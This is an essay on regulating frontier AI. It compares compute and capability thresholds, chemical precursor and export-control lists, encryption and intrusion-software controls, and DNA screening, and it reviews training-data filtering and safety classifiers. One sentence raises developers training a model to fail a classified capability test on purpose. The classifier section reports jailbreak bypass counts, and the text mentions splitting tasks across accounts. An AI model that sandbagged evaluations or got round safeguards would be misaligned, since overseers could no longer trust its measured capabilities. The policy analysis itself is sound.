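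Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a trigger that depends on what a model can do. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out computer attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be a "covered frontier model". A developer can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

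| Rule | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Ability to do a wide range of tasks | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction, security, reports of serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days |
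| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Similar disclosures, incident reports within 72 hours, a filing with the state's AI office |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability above a classified threshold | An invitation to share the model before release |

The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 is larger than it looks. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about:

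6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The European presumption covers this model, but the California and New York laws do not. The developer would have to train a model with about 1.1 trillion weights on the same data to reach 10^26 operations.

In Reed's terms, a computing threshold is not even implementation-neutral. If two models are equally good at finding software flaws, the threshold can cover the one trained less efficiently and miss the other. The executive order would treat both models alike, but it is still not indifferent to technology, because it would not cover a fuzzing tool that found the same flaws without AI.

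### Why single out AI at all?

The best argument for an AI-specific law is that older laws often have nothing to apply to, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Even where an older law applies, such as the law against computer fraud, it generally does not require a developer to disclose its test results beforehand.

A law that names a technology is sometimes narrower than a neutral one. If a legislature tried to fill this gap with neutral language, it might require anyone whose product could help cause a catastrophe to publish a safety plan. That would also cover fertiliser makers, suppliers of laboratory equipment and perhaps publishers of chemistry textbooks, most of whom already have rules suited to their trade.

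AI models can also be misaligned or give a novice the skill to do harm, and few other products pose these dangers. This argument for AI-specific law is weaker for harms such as unfair hiring, because an employer can discriminate just as easily with a spreadsheet or a gut feeling, and a technology-neutral law against discrimination can already hold the employer responsible.

Britain began much closer to neutrality. Its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave existing regulators five principles, including safety and fairness, to apply to the uses of AI in their own fields, rather than assigning rules or risk levels to whole technologies. A medicines regulator would judge a diagnostic tool and a financial regulator would judge a lending model, without a new statute. This approach works well for single-purpose tools, but it leaves no regulator clearly responsible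 for a general-purpose model until someone applies it to a particular use.

British governments have partly accepted this criticism. Caputo noted in early 2025 that the government had promised a frontier AI bill that year, but none has passed. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first. He wants them to cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain is therefore moving towards rules on the technology while delaying its own law.

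### How quickly a threshold dates

Computing power is a convenient trigger for regulation because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because a threshold based on it spares nearly all small companies. But the relationship between computing power and danger keeps changing, while a threshold that Congress or a state legislature writes into a statute stays fixed. SB 1047's threshold would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics also expected it to cover routine development that was no longer at the frontier.

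Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in a little over three years, so a developer could train a model with that capability while staying far below the California threshold. The American thresholds would therefore miss more of the dangerous models. Computing would also get cheaper over the same period, so more ordinary models would cross 10^25 operations and fall under the European presumption.

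SB 53 counts the computing power a developer uses for reinforcement learning and other later training, which partly answers the objection that progress no longer comes mainly from pre-training. It does not count the computing power a model uses to answer a customer's question, although that can also make the model more capable. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and the European Commission can change the EU's threshold. In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan considered letting a regulator update such criteria but thought this might also prove difficult.

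The AI Act imposes its systemic-risk duties on models, but Caputo notes that the danger may increasingly come from systems and agents that combine a model with tools and other software. A developer could make an agent much better at cyberattacks by giving it better tools, without increasing the number of training operations.

A capability trigger avoids much of this. A small model that can carry out serious computer attacks meets the test however little it cost to train. But someone has to run the test, usually after most of the training is over, and the test covers only the subject it was written for. A model with modest hacking skills that could help someone make a biological virus more contagious would not qualify under Executive Order 14409.

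The order's trigger is also secret. The test questions should stay classified, since developers could train a model to fail them on purpose and attackers could learn what worries the government most. There seems to be less reason to keep developers from knowing roughly where the threshold is. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simpler computing or capability screen, which officials would update, so that developers know whether to expect a review. That seems sensible, partly because computing power can work fairly well as a first filter.

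The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, because those centres do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared government officials would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends published criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order does not provide.

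### Naming a technology and restricting it

SB 53 names frontier models, but it allows a developer to release one that is good at hacking if the developer publishes the required documents. Brookings describes the law as relying on transparency and disclosure rather than control or restrictions on capabilities. The New York and Illinois laws are similar, though critics sometimes treat any law that names AI as a restriction on AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of a consensus, in these laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

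The American Enterprise Institute published a case against precautionary AI rules in 2024, but its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

The European Act goes further by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to reduce the risks they find, and by allowing the Commission to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or order a recall. The Act can therefore be used to restrict models themselves, though developers mostly encounter it as a duty to test and document.

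A technology-neutral law can be more restrictive than any of these frontier AI laws. For example, a state could make every company fully liable for any billion-dollar attack that its product helped cause. The law would not mention AI, but it might stop a developer from ever publishing open weights. Technology neutrality is therefore a poor guide to how much a law will burden benign uses. That burden depends more on whether the law requires a document or prevents a release.

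A computing threshold, like a spending test, is easier to tolerate when it triggers only disclosure, because if SB 53 covers a harmless model, the developer just writes some unnecessary reports. Missing a dangerous model is harder to excuse, because if the model falls below the threshold, its developer doesn't even have to disclose.

### The framework that nobody has published

Executive Order 14409 imposes no formal restrictions. One section covers network defence, including help for rural hospitals and local utilities. Another directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under older criminal statutes that include the 1952 wire fraud law. The section on frontier models is voluntary and states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance before release.

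The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to possible gaps in this arrangement. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would be a target for attackers.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Staff from large technology companies reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and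 a coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

The framework's treatment of open-weight models is known only from leaks. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who said the vetting would not apply to such models. The report does not limit the exemption to American models, although it says the framework focuses on leading American developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes a narrower provision, under which the framework does not restrict open models after their release.

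Reviewing an open-weight model after release could not achieve much, so if the framework exempts these models before release, it gives up the only chance for a review to prevent permanent harm. A capability test would already exclude models too weak to worry about, so the usual defence of the exemption, that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, does not justify it. The exemption makes a difference only for open models capable enough to be covered.

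### Is it a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing, whatever the order says. He concedes that no single step created such a system, but argues that the steps together did. The export order of 12 June showed what could happen to a company that displeased the government. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, and said the government had asked it to do so. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

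For those twelve days, OpenAI behaved much like a company waiting for a licence. It had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing, even if nobody threatened it. Conner also points out that a secret system is open to abuse, because a president could favour a company he had invested in or give one political party early access to a model before an election. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to tell under the present arrangement.

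The argument has two weak points. The episode happened before agencies had finished the framework, so it is better evidence of how the administration behaved in June and July than of how the framework works. Conner also calls the export order a stark contradiction of the promise not to require licences, but that promise covers only one section of Executive Order 14409. The Commerce Department acted under export law, which that section does not mention.

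Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory system under this order, because the order invokes no statute authorising one, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. That may be one reason to prefer informal requests, since a company's agreement to delay a release leaves no formal decision for a court to review. If Conner is right, developers have the burdens of licensing without the published criteria and right of appeal that a statutory licence would provide.

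He would keep the government's power over dangerous models and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article dated 13 October, the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered and whether a developer that took part could also share a model with foreign governments.

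The White House has added another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with Trump on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

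Congress may yet replace some of this with law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to go further, with a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care is an old and fairly technology-neutral idea, since doctors and drivers have one too. The power to block a model directly restricts the technology, and the Senate would have to decide what evidence the government needs before blocking one.

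## Export-control and chemical precursor lists as models for AI rules

A law that lets a government block unsafe AI models must specify which models it covers. Governments have long had a similar problem with chemicals, because some ingredients of chemical weapons, bombs and methamphetamine are also used in shampoo, hair bleach and cold medicine. They mostly handle it with lists that name each item, set an amount above which controls begin, and exempt the rest of the trade.

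### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, starts with a ban that depends on purpose. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, according to the definitions on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants under the treaty. A drug company may keep a few grams of a poison for research, for example, but would struggle to justify storing a warehouse full of it. The same test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, applies to precursors, the chemicals used to make toxic ones.

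The treaty also has three schedules of named chemicals. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that these identify the chemicals that governments have to declare and inspectors have to check, but do not define chemical weapons. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, no schedule named the Novichok agents, but using one as a weapon was still illegal under the general purpose criterion. The treaty's members agreed to add the agents to the schedules in 2019.

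The schedules grade chemicals by danger and by how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 chemicals have been weapons or could easily become weapons, and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Industry may make Schedule 3 chemicals on a huge scale, and the declaration form has a category for plants that produce over 100,000 tonnes a year. OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* gives everyday uses for all three:

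| Schedule | Example | Ordinary use | Declaration needed above | Inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saxitoxin | Testing for shellfish poisoning | 100 g a year, for medicine or research | Any declared facility |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| 3 | Triethanolamine | Shampoo and household cleaners | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |

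The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits each country to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. Both countries must give 30 days' notice before one sends any to the other, though a hospital that needs 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for a diagnosis does not have to wait. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the annex lists lower thresholds for the most dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, at 1 kg or 100 kg for a declaration and ten times as much for an inspection.

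Only plants that produce a Schedule 3 chemical have to declare it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A factory that buys triethanolamine and mixes it into shampoo therefore does not have to declare it. An exporter who sends a Schedule 3 chemical to a country outside the treaty needs a certificate that names the final user, states the use and includes a promise not to pass the chemical on. Plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals must also declare themselves, which gives inspectors some information about factories that could switch to making more dangerous chemicals.

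### Hair bleach and cold medicine

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* limits the strength at which shops can sell the public chemicals that could be used to make a bomb. Anyone can buy hydrogen peroxide at up to 12% by weight, which is strong enough to bleach hair. A country may license members of the public to buy it at up to 35%, but no higher, after considering their need, criminal record and storage arrangements. The corresponding limits for sulphuric acid are 15% and 40%.

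Businesses can still buy stronger products for their trade. The buyer must show identification and state the intended use, and the seller must judge whether that use fits the business. The seller must also keep the record for 18 months and report any suspicious transaction within 24 hours. One warning sign is a customer who cannot plausibly explain what the chemical is for. Acetone, which is in nail polish remover, is on a separate list with no limit on strength. Shops can sell it freely but must report suspicious purchases.

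According to the regulation's preamble, legislators setting the limits considered how threatening each chemical was, how much of it people traded, and whether some concentration would still serve legitimate purposes while making a bomb significantly less likely. The last test is the most useful for AI because it reduces the problem of separating good uses from bad ones to finding a numerical limit.

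American rules on pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that criminals can turn into methamphetamine, limit the amount a person can buy instead of the strength. Under eCFR's *Retail Sale of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), a shop may sell one person at most 3.6 grams a day. It has to keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check photo identification and keep a log of sales for two years. It doesn't have to log the sale of a single packet with no more than 60 milligrams. DEA's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006) adds that it is illegal to buy more than 9 grams in 30 days, or about 366 tablets of the common 30-milligram size.

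Regulators reached these amounts by tightening earlier ones. The Federal Register (1996) set a threshold of 48 grams, which it described as up to 244 days' supply. A later law cut this to 9 grams per transaction, according to the Federal Register's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006). At the same dose, today's daily limit is about 18 days' supply, so it hardly affects someone with a cold.

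Neither system has stopped determined criminals. The European Union replaced its 2013 rules on explosives precursors partly because they had not done enough to keep criminals from getting the chemicals, and Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks European law, lists another revision in preparation. In the United States, police found far fewer small methamphetamine laboratories after the sales limits took effect. But the number later rose again as people bought the precursor in groups, with each member buying a legal amount, and large producers in Mexico switched to a different precursor. The lists made some crimes harder while placing little burden on everyone else, and it is reasonable to want the same from an AI rule.

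### Would a model capability fit on a list?

Export-control and chemical precursor lists depend on an item that regulators can name, a quantity they can measure, a physical point the item must pass through, and buyers the seller can identify.

A rule can easily name a model, as the June order did, but it then covers everything the model can do, and a specific capability is harder to define. One entry in the OPCW's Schedule 1 can cover a whole family of nerve agents by describing their chemical structure, and a chemist can work out whether a new molecule belongs to the family. Nobody has a comparable description of the ability to find exploitable flaws in software. The closest substitute is a test score, but a model's score may change with the tools it has and how the questions are worded.

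Two purchases of 3.6 grams of a chemical add up to 7.2 grams, and a buyer who uses them has none left. Even a reliable score for a model would not work this way, because a model's help does not add up like weight and answering questions does not use up its capability. A ceiling like the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals would therefore restrict little, since one copy of the weights can be used in an unlimited number of attacks, given enough computers to run it.

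A regulator could still use a score like the limit on hydrogen peroxide's strength, by restricting the public to models below a certain level of hacking ability. People who want help with cover letters would lose very little, just as people who bleach their hair do not need 35% peroxide. But an engineer looking for flaws in a water utility's pump software needs a model with the same hacking ability that an intruder would need, so the engineer would need something like a professional buyer's exemption.

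Only some AI models have a physical point where someone can control access, roughly as sellers control access to chemical precursors at a pharmacy counter. A hosted model has one because it answers every request from computers that the developer controls. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control access to them, and anyone with a copy can make more. A chemical plant can also lose track of its products, but a thief cannot copy the chemicals in a stolen drum.

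Developers of hosted models could identify their customers, and the pseudoephedrine rules show that shops can check identification even for a cheap household product. However, the account holder is often not the person making the request, and a developer that knows its corporate customer may know nothing about that company's users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access*, a June 2026 note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that requests may reach a controlled model through internal tools, autonomous agents and software that selects models automatically. Attackers can also split a task across accounts, as groups buying pseudoephedrine to make methamphetamine split their purchases.

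### Encryption and intrusion software

In the early 1990s, the United States listed strong encryption software as a munition under its export controls. Regulators could name the item they were controlling and had a good measure of its strength, the length of the secret key. Companies could export products with 40-bit keys fairly easily, because a government could break keys that short, but they needed special permission for most stronger products.

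Export rules on encryption software had no effective physical point of control. PGP, Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program, spread abroad over the internet after its release in 1991. The government opened a criminal investigation but dropped it in 1996. Zimmermann also published the source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. Protesters printed the code of another encryption algorithm on a T-shirt, shown by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

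Court rulings and executive decisions gradually undid the controls. By 2000, companies could export mass-market products with strong encryption after a single government review. Some of the damage lasted longer because websites had built in support for the weak keys. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could still force many sites to use those keys, which put ordinary visitors at risk.

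Export controls on encryption are a strong precedent for the difficulty of containing software, but a weaker one for the burdens of controlling AI. Encryption mainly protects its users, and governments feared it because it hid criminals' messages from the police. A model that can write a working attack might do harm more directly, so a government could reasonably accept greater burdens to control it.

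A control on hacking tools is a closer comparison. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each country controls under its own export law. In 2013 the group added an entry on "intrusion software" after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The entry described software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions.

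The drafters saw that this description fitted many legitimate tools, so they controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, rather than the software itself. But security researchers routinely explain how attacks work so that others can prevent them. If an American researcher found a flaw in a German company's product and sent the company a working demonstration, that message could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and the researcher might need an export licence to report the flaw.

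The Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the entry in 2015 but withdrew them because security companies and researchers objected strongly. HP stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries narrowed the entry. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed the Amazon research on Fable 5, helped negotiate the change. The new text exempted information shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and limited part of the control to software for the command and control of intrusion software.

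The first version failed because attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so no technical description could separate them. The fix was an exemption based on what people were doing with the information, much like the general purpose criterion for chemicals. It took four years, and defenders had to work under the bad rule in the meantime. An AI list that described hacking ability in technical terms would probably need the same exemption from the start.

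### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added model weights to the US export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced the measure together with new controls on advanced chips. Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including operations after pre-training. According to the National Law Review, a company needed a licence to export such weights to any country. The government would apply a presumption of approval to exports to a group of allies and a presumption of denial to all others.

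The rule did not apply to open-weight models, or to closed models weaker than the best open one. The second exception was sensible because it lifted the control automatically once people could download an equally good model. But a developer could avoid the control by publishing a model's weights for everyone, including the countries the rule was meant to exclude.

The entry controlled the file containing the model's weights. Under the Commerce Department's usual view that using software remotely is not an export, a hospital in Brazil could have kept using a controlled model on American computers. The rule would have preserved most ordinary uses while keeping the weights out of data centres where a foreign government might seize them. It would have done little about an attacker who used the same hosted service as the hospital. A model-level rule can place little burden on users if it restricts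 who holds the weights rather than who sends requests.

Nobody learned how well the rule would work. Companies had to comply from 15 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), but two days before that the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole framework. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend countries outside the favoured group. The withdrawal shows that the new government disliked the framework, but it is not evidence that controls on weights fail.

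### How access at home becomes an export

Export law can also apply when nothing crosses a border. When an American company gives a foreign national controlled technology or source code inside the United States, lawyers call it a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule exists because a person can learn in an American laboratory how to make something and take that knowledge home.

If an engineer from India works in Seattle on a temporary visa and her employer lets her copy the weights of a controlled model, the employer may need the same licence it would need to send the weights to India. It would not need one if she were a permanent resident of the United States. The 2025 rule exempted these "deemed exports" when they were made to permanent regular employees of certain companies. The June 2026 order made no such exception for Anthropic's foreign staff, and it extended the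 deemed-export approach to people who only used the models.

An end-use certificate records who will use a chemical and for what, and nationality is a poor substitute for that information. A deemed-export rule, which restricts access by nationality, makes some sense for the few people who can copy a model's weights, since a foreign government may pressure its citizens to hand them over. It makes much less sense for the millions of people who use a hosted model, because they see only its answers and cannot copy the weights.

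### Drafting an entry for pathogen enhancement

Suppose a legislature wants to control "assistance with pathogen enhancement", meaning help with making a virus or bacterium more dangerous. A first draft of the list entry might read:

> Any model that can substantially help to change a listed pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes more severe disease, infects a new species, or escapes existing vaccines or treatments.

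This definition covers the work that worries biosecurity experts, but also a lot of vaccine research. A team updating the flu vaccine wants to know which changes in the virus would let it escape the current vaccine. Researchers sometimes adapt a human virus to infect mice so they can test a vaccine on mice before people. A model that could help with either project would meet the definition, and because the entry applies to the model, everyone else who used it would also need a licence.

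The drafters could exempt vaccine development. The US health department's 2017 framework for reviewing research on enhanced pathogens excluded work on developing and producing vaccines. But a funding agency reviews a named laboratory with a written plan, and it can ask questions and withhold the money. A hosted model often receives only a few lines of text, and an attacker can type "this is for a vaccine" as easily as a scientist can, so the exemption would not be worth much without a check on the user.

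A tighter list of pathogens would free most microbiologists from the rule. It would not help the flu researchers, because a dangerous flu strain would surely be on the list. It would also miss a user who learned a method by asking about a harmless relative of a listed virus and then applied it to that virus. Chemical lists have a similar weakness, because regulators have to keep adding chemicals as producers change their methods. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/314* (2026) brought nine more chemicals under control, including precursors of amphetamine and synthetic cathinones, another group of stimulants.

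The legislature might instead limit the entry to models that score better than most trained virologists on a test of laboratory problems. But the test would measure general skill in virology, which also makes a model useful to a vaccine team, so the best research tools would be the first to need a licence.

The entry improves most if it stops describing models and starts describing help:

> Detailed help with enhancing a listed pathogen, unless the user belongs to an institution that the authorities have approved for such work, and the help fits the approved project.

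The second version resembles the general purpose criterion, since the type and amount of help must fit a stated purpose. A vaccine team could get its forecast, and the rule wouldn't affect someone who wanted a cover letter. For hosted models, it would therefore restrict one subject rather than the whole model. But a scientist at a small university without approval would have to wait or do without, and somebody would have to decide where ordinary advice ends and detailed help begins. The rule would also do nothing about open-weight models, because no seller is present to check the user.

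### Which parts transfer

The chemical treaty's tiers transfer well to AI rules. The treaty's schedules list both a shampoo ingredient and a nerve agent but treat them very differently. An AI rule could leave textbook biology alone, require a record of some advanced laboratory advice, and reserve help with enhancing pathogens for approved institutions. The boundaries would be less exact than a 30-tonne threshold, but regulators could start with the requests that have the fewest legitimate uses. For example, a vaccine project would hardly ever need help hiding a purchase from a supplier's security check.

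End-user checks can also be applied to hosted models, where they take the form of trusted access. The European rules on explosives precursors suggest checking more than identity, because they require sellers to compare a buyer's stated purpose with the buyer's trade. A request for fertiliser is therefore less suspicious from a farmer than from an accountant. An AI company could make the same comparison when a hospital asks to test its own network, and review the hospital's access if it began testing another organisation's.

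The European procedure for adding to the lists would have been useful in June 2026. A member state with reasonable grounds to think that an unlisted chemical could be used to make a bomb can restrict it at once. The state must immediately give its reasons to the European Commission and the other member states, and the Commission has 60 days to decide whether to overrule it. A similar rule for AI would let a government act quickly but require it to justify its decision to a body that could reverse it. Sixty days would be too long for a model that earns much of its revenue in a few months, but legislators could shorten the period.

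Quantity limits mostly do not transfer to AI models, and neither does the assumption that a listed item stays the same. A 12% hydrogen peroxide solution does not get stronger over time, but a developer can improve a listed model with better tools or more training. Even drug regulators find fixed lists too slow. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed merging its two laws on drug precursors into one that, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), would adapt better to changes in the drug market. An AI list would need revision much more often, and a general ban on using AI to make weapons would have to cover whatever the list missed.

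The best use of a list may be on the physical materials that an attacker needs after getting help from a model. Synthetic DNA is the clearest case. A laboratory that wants a particular stretch of DNA can order it from a company that makes it to order. Many suppliers then screen the order in roughly these steps:

1. Software compares the requested sequence with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
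2. If nothing matches, the supplier makes the DNA and sends it.
3. If something matches, staff check who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.
4. The supplier fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

DNA synthesis screening has all four features that a model capability partly lacks. A sequence can be named, its length and its similarity to a dangerous sequence can be measured, a machine has to make the DNA, and the parcel needs a delivery address. The vaccine team can get what it needs by answering a few questions, and most customers are never delayed. Screening also works whether the attacker got advice from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

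Screening DNA orders also has gaps. An attacker can look for a supplier that does not screen, divide an order between several companies or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening software missed their sequences, and they worked with suppliers on a fix that caught most of them. A 2024 American framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screened, but it did not bind private buyers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

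These gaps in DNA screening look easier to close than gaps in a list of model capabilities, because legislators could require every supplier and machine maker to screen, and suppliers could share information about suspicious orders. Computer attacks have no equivalent of a DNA order to check, because an intruder doesn't need to order physical materials from a supplier.

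## Restricting hazardous domains inside a general-purpose model

The redrafted list entry on pathogen enhancement would restrict only one subject in a hosted model. AI developers already try to limit what a model will do in a single hazardous subject, using domain-level safeguards. They can leave the subject out of the training data, use a safety classifier to block requests about it, or reserve it for vetted users. How much these safeguards hinder ordinary work depends on how cleanly that work can be separated from the dangerous work, which was the issue in the second premise of the argument against restricting models.

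### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

A model should not be able to explain a subject that was missing from its training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch, some on text without hazardous biology. The researchers came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their models had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by today's standards.

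The filtering had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents passed and went into the training data. A small classifier could then check the remaining 8% and add the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded the whole 8%. In the last phase of training, which used more specialised text, the blocklist alone discarded 9.4% of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together discarded 5%. The classifier therefore labelled nearly half of the documents the blocklist caught as harmless.

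To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used a multiple-choice test on topics close to biological weapons. Anyone could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a harder version, which did not show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects outside biology did not appear to drop.

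The filtered models also gained little of the missing knowledge when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of text about those topics. Methods for suppressing knowledge a model has already acquired usually fail after a few hundred steps of such training, whereas filtering held up for 10,000. That durability makes filtering especially useful for open-weight models, since the developer cannot put a classifier in front of a downloaded copy.

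The main drawback of filtering is that it withholds knowledge from people who need it for good reasons. When O'Brien and colleagues checked whether knowledge of harmless biology had survived the filter, they excluded virology and medical genomics because these subjects overlapped too much with the test of hazardous knowledge. A filtered model can therefore still help a student revising cell biology, but it lacks much of what a team updating the flu vaccine needs. The developer also has to choose what to remove before pre-training, so mistakes are expensive to correct.

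A developer could restore a filtered model's access to some of the removed knowledge. The filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. This is a weakness if the model can search the web, although an attacker who can find the right paper could also read it directly. For hosted models, the researchers suggest keeping sensitive papers in a database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user.

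It is unclear how well filtering would work on a frontier model, which might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. By 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained exactly what it removed or how it checked the results.

### Safety classifiers

A classifier leaves the knowledge in the model and blocks some requests that would draw on it. Anthropic's researchers write rules for what to block and allow, which they call a constitution, and train the classifier on artificial examples based on those rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), an early system made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

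*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computation. While Claude writes an answer, a simple statistical test called a probe uses numbers that the model has already computed, so running it takes almost no extra computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of requests to a full classifier, a small language model that evaluates the request and the answer together. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier) and blocks the answer if the result is too high. In a background trial, the system flagged 0.05% of a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

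The table compares this system with its predecessors. A bypass counts as serious if it got the model to give harmful details on more than five of eight test questions about mass-casualty weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One check on both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
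| Cheap check, then a costly one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a costly check | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in cost. If the first design costs about as much as the system from 2025, the last one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but most of that drop had already occurred by the first design in the table, which reached 0.073%. The last three designs had such similar numbers of bypasses that their order could be due to chance.

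An average over all requests also doesn't show whose requests are refused. If one request in 200 concerns advanced biology and all the refusals are of those requests, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that biologists have 10% of their requests refused. Something like this probably happens, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

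### Ten hazardous requests in a million

Hazardous requests are probably very rare, and this means that even an accurate classifier will be wrong nearly every time it flags something. Suppose 10 requests in a million are hazardous, and a classifier catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Hazardous requests stopped: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Benign requests stopped: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

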